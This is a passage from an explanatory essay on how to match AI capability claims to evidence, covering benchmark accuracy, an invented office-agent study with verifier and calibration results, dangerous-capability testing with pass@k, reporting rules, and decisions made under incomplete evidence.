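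NIST tested its methods on 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A result can therefore be good evidence that model A beat model B on a benchmark without being good evidence that model A is better at that sort of question.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model's answers are, which matters to someone who plans to ask each question only once. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about tables of penguins and the other about logical fallacies. When the models answered the same question again, their results were more likely to change on the fallacy questions.

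### What the three results support

In the invented study, the agent passed 59% of the same 300 tasks without the verifier. With it, the agent passed 39 tasks that it had failed before and failed 12 that it had passed, a net gain of 27 tasks, or 9 percentage points. If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from roughly 4 to 14 points. The verifier used only information that a deployed agent would have, so the gain doesn't depend on privileged information.

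This ablation shows that switching on the verifier caused the gain, but not that better checking was the reason. Whenever the verifier rejects something, the agent also gets another chance to revise. To test whether the extra revisions explain the gain, an evaluator could give the agent the same number of revisions without the verifier's comments. If the score still rose by 9 points, they would.

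The calibration error of 0.04 is low, but it doesn't show that the agent can tell its successes from its failures, and it may not hold on new tasks. Since the agent's success rate is 68%, an error of 0.04 means its average confidence must be between 64% and 72%. If its success rate fell to 40% on new task families and its confidence stayed the same, the calibration error would be at least 0.24.

| Result (invented) | Widest claim it supports | A claim that goes too far | Experiment that would close the gap |
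|---|---|---|---|
| 68% on hidden tests in 12 known families | This agent completes about 68% of new tasks from these families in one attempt, with the same tools and time limit | The agent can handle office administration | Test the frozen agent on many families that nobody used in tuning it |
| The verifier adds 9 points | In this agent and on these families, switching on the verifier raises success by about 9 points | The agent can recognise its own mistakes, so a verifier will improve its work anywhere | Compare it with equal revisions and no verifier comments, on known and new families |
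| Calibration error of 0.04 | On these families, stated confidence is close to the success rate on average | The agent knows when it has failed, so users can trust its confident answers on new work | Measure AUROC on these tasks, then calibration and AUROC on new families |

The three results may look stronger together than they are. They show that the agent succeeds most of the time, checks its work and has well-calibrated confidence, but all three come from the same 12 task families. Even combined, they don't test whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar ones.

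One further experiment could fill most of the gaps. The company could write 10 tasks in each of 20 new families, keep them hidden from everyone who works on the agent, and run the agent with the verifier, without it, and with the extra revisions alone, recording the agent's confidence each time. If the new families varied as much as the old ones, the success rate would have a margin of error of about 13 points, which is wide, but the experiment would directly measure what the company wants to claim.

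### Safety decisions

A customer wants to know whether an agent will reliably do useful work, while a safety evaluator often wants to know whether it could ever do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. Evidence that an agent can do something and evidence that it can't are not equally easy to get.

One verified success can prove that an ability exists. If an agent breaks into a realistic test network, it can do so under those conditions, even if its other attempts failed. To verify a success, the evaluator has to rule out leaked answers, a faulty grader, human help and lucky guesses. A single success doesn't show that the agent is reliable, but someone who wants to do harm may not need it to be.

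Failure is harder to interpret than success. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a result that contradicts a prediction: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment didn't test the prediction properly. An agent that fails a break-in task may lack the skill, but the hidden tests might also have rejected a method that worked. Or the scaffold might have discarded reasoning the agent needed, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Better prompts, tools or training could also raise the score after a safety evaluation has ended.

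Too few attempts can also hide an ability. Bean and colleagues cite an evaluation by Phuong and others in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models rarely produced. The tasks were possible for the models but unlikely to be solved in any one attempt. Suppose an agent has a 0.3% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent:

- chance of no success in 100 attempts: 0.997^100 = 74%
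- chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts: 1 − 0.997^1000 = 95%

An evaluator who stopped after 100 attempts would probably see no successes, while an attacker who could make 1,000 would probably succeed. With no successes in 100 attempts, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 3%, and only for the setup they tried.

Some of the usual scoring advice is reversed when the claim is about whether an agent is dangerous. Pass@k overstates what most customers get, but it is the better measure of danger because an attacker can usually tell which attempt broke into the network. Hints from the evaluator would undermine a claim that the agent can do the task alone, but they strengthen a claim that it can't, because an agent that fails even with expert hints and perfect selection among its attempts is less likely to succeed without them.

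A claim of inability needs the same five parts as a claim of ability. "The model can't break into networks" is too broad. A better claim is that this model failed in all 1,000 attempts at these 40 networks, using these tools and hints and the three strongest scaffolds the evaluators could build. Even that claim is out of date once somebody builds a better scaffold. If a mistake could cause serious harm, the people responsible should leave a margin between what the tests found and what they treat as safe, and repeat the tests as tools improve.

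### Proposed reporting rules

Readers can match a claim to its evidence only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and include:

- how people checked the benchmark, and which tasks they removed
- any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state
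- what the evaluator did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks as well. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal software test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't say what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Outsiders can't tell what the 4.6-point gain means. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI's audits of the two SWE-bench sets for giving overall findings without labelling each task. With those labels, other evaluators could have rescored their own agents on the sound tasks.

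A report should describe the scaffold and grader in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. It should list the model version, prompts, tools, time and cost limits, the number of attempts and how the evaluator chose among them, as well as the grader's version, its rule for success and any known errors. Wiedmann and colleagues found that comparing two setups reliably took about five runs of each, so the report should also give the number of runs and how much the results varied. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the system's outputs and the evaluation code, which would let others rescore the work by a different standard. However, outputs can reveal hidden tasks, so an evaluator may have to wait until the tasks are retired to publish them.

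Reporting results by family takes little extra work because the evaluator already has them. The office agent's average would badly mislead a company whose work falls mostly in the 20% family.

Some of this may become standard practice. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until the end of March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide for voluntary use that covers both language models and agents. An audit trail lets readers find out that a benchmark is bad before they rely on it, though it doesn't fix the benchmark.

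### Deciding before the evidence is complete

A manager choosing software this month might find such carefully limited claims too narrow to use. The company's work won't match the 12 task families exactly, and nobody will build 20 new ones before the contract is due. Regulators have a similar problem. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk, and regulators can't postpone every classification until the science improves.

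The objection is right that people have to act on incomplete evidence. But a wider claim wouldn't give them any more evidence, and would hide the part of the decision that is a bet. A narrow claim can also be more useful than it looks. Suppose each correct result from the office agent saves $20 of staff time, and each error that nobody catches costs $200. A human review costs $5 and, to keep the sums simple, catches every error. If p is the agent's success rate:

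value per task without review = 20p − 200(1 − p)

value per task with review = 20p − 5

Skipping the review is worthwhile only if the agent fails on fewer than one task in 40. Even in its best task families, its measured failure rate is 4%, or one in 25, so the manager should have people review all of its work. With review, the agent saves money whenever it succeeds more than 25% of the time, which it did in 11 of the 12 families. The family with a 32% success rate is a close call, because 25 tasks are too few to distinguish 32% clearly from 25%.

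The same calculation also works for a task family that nobody has tested. The manager doesn't know p for that family, but the company can lose at most $5 per reviewed task, so trying 25 tasks risks at most $125. The manager can therefore start now without believing that the agent "can handle office administration", and the trial will give the company its own first estimate of p for that family.

This works because a person can catch the errors with little effort before they do damage. It would be a poor plan if nobody could check or undo the work, or if the reviewer were another AI model that was right little more than half the time, as in the experiments of Cuadron and Gupta. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set the risk they will accept before looking at the evidence, and demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. An agent that helps sort hospital patients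 would need strict tests and independent replication, while one that plays puzzle games would need much less.

Some decisions need less evidence because they are comparisons. A manager who has already decided to buy an agent only needs to know which of two is better. Salaudeen and colleagues note that methods that improve results across several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks too. A consistent lead on varied tests is therefore a reasonable guide to which agent is better, though a weaker guide to whether either is good enough.

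For policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the method to three questions: what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. If they don't match and the decision can't wait, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest recording the gaps, the steps to limit harm, and a date to review the evidence again.
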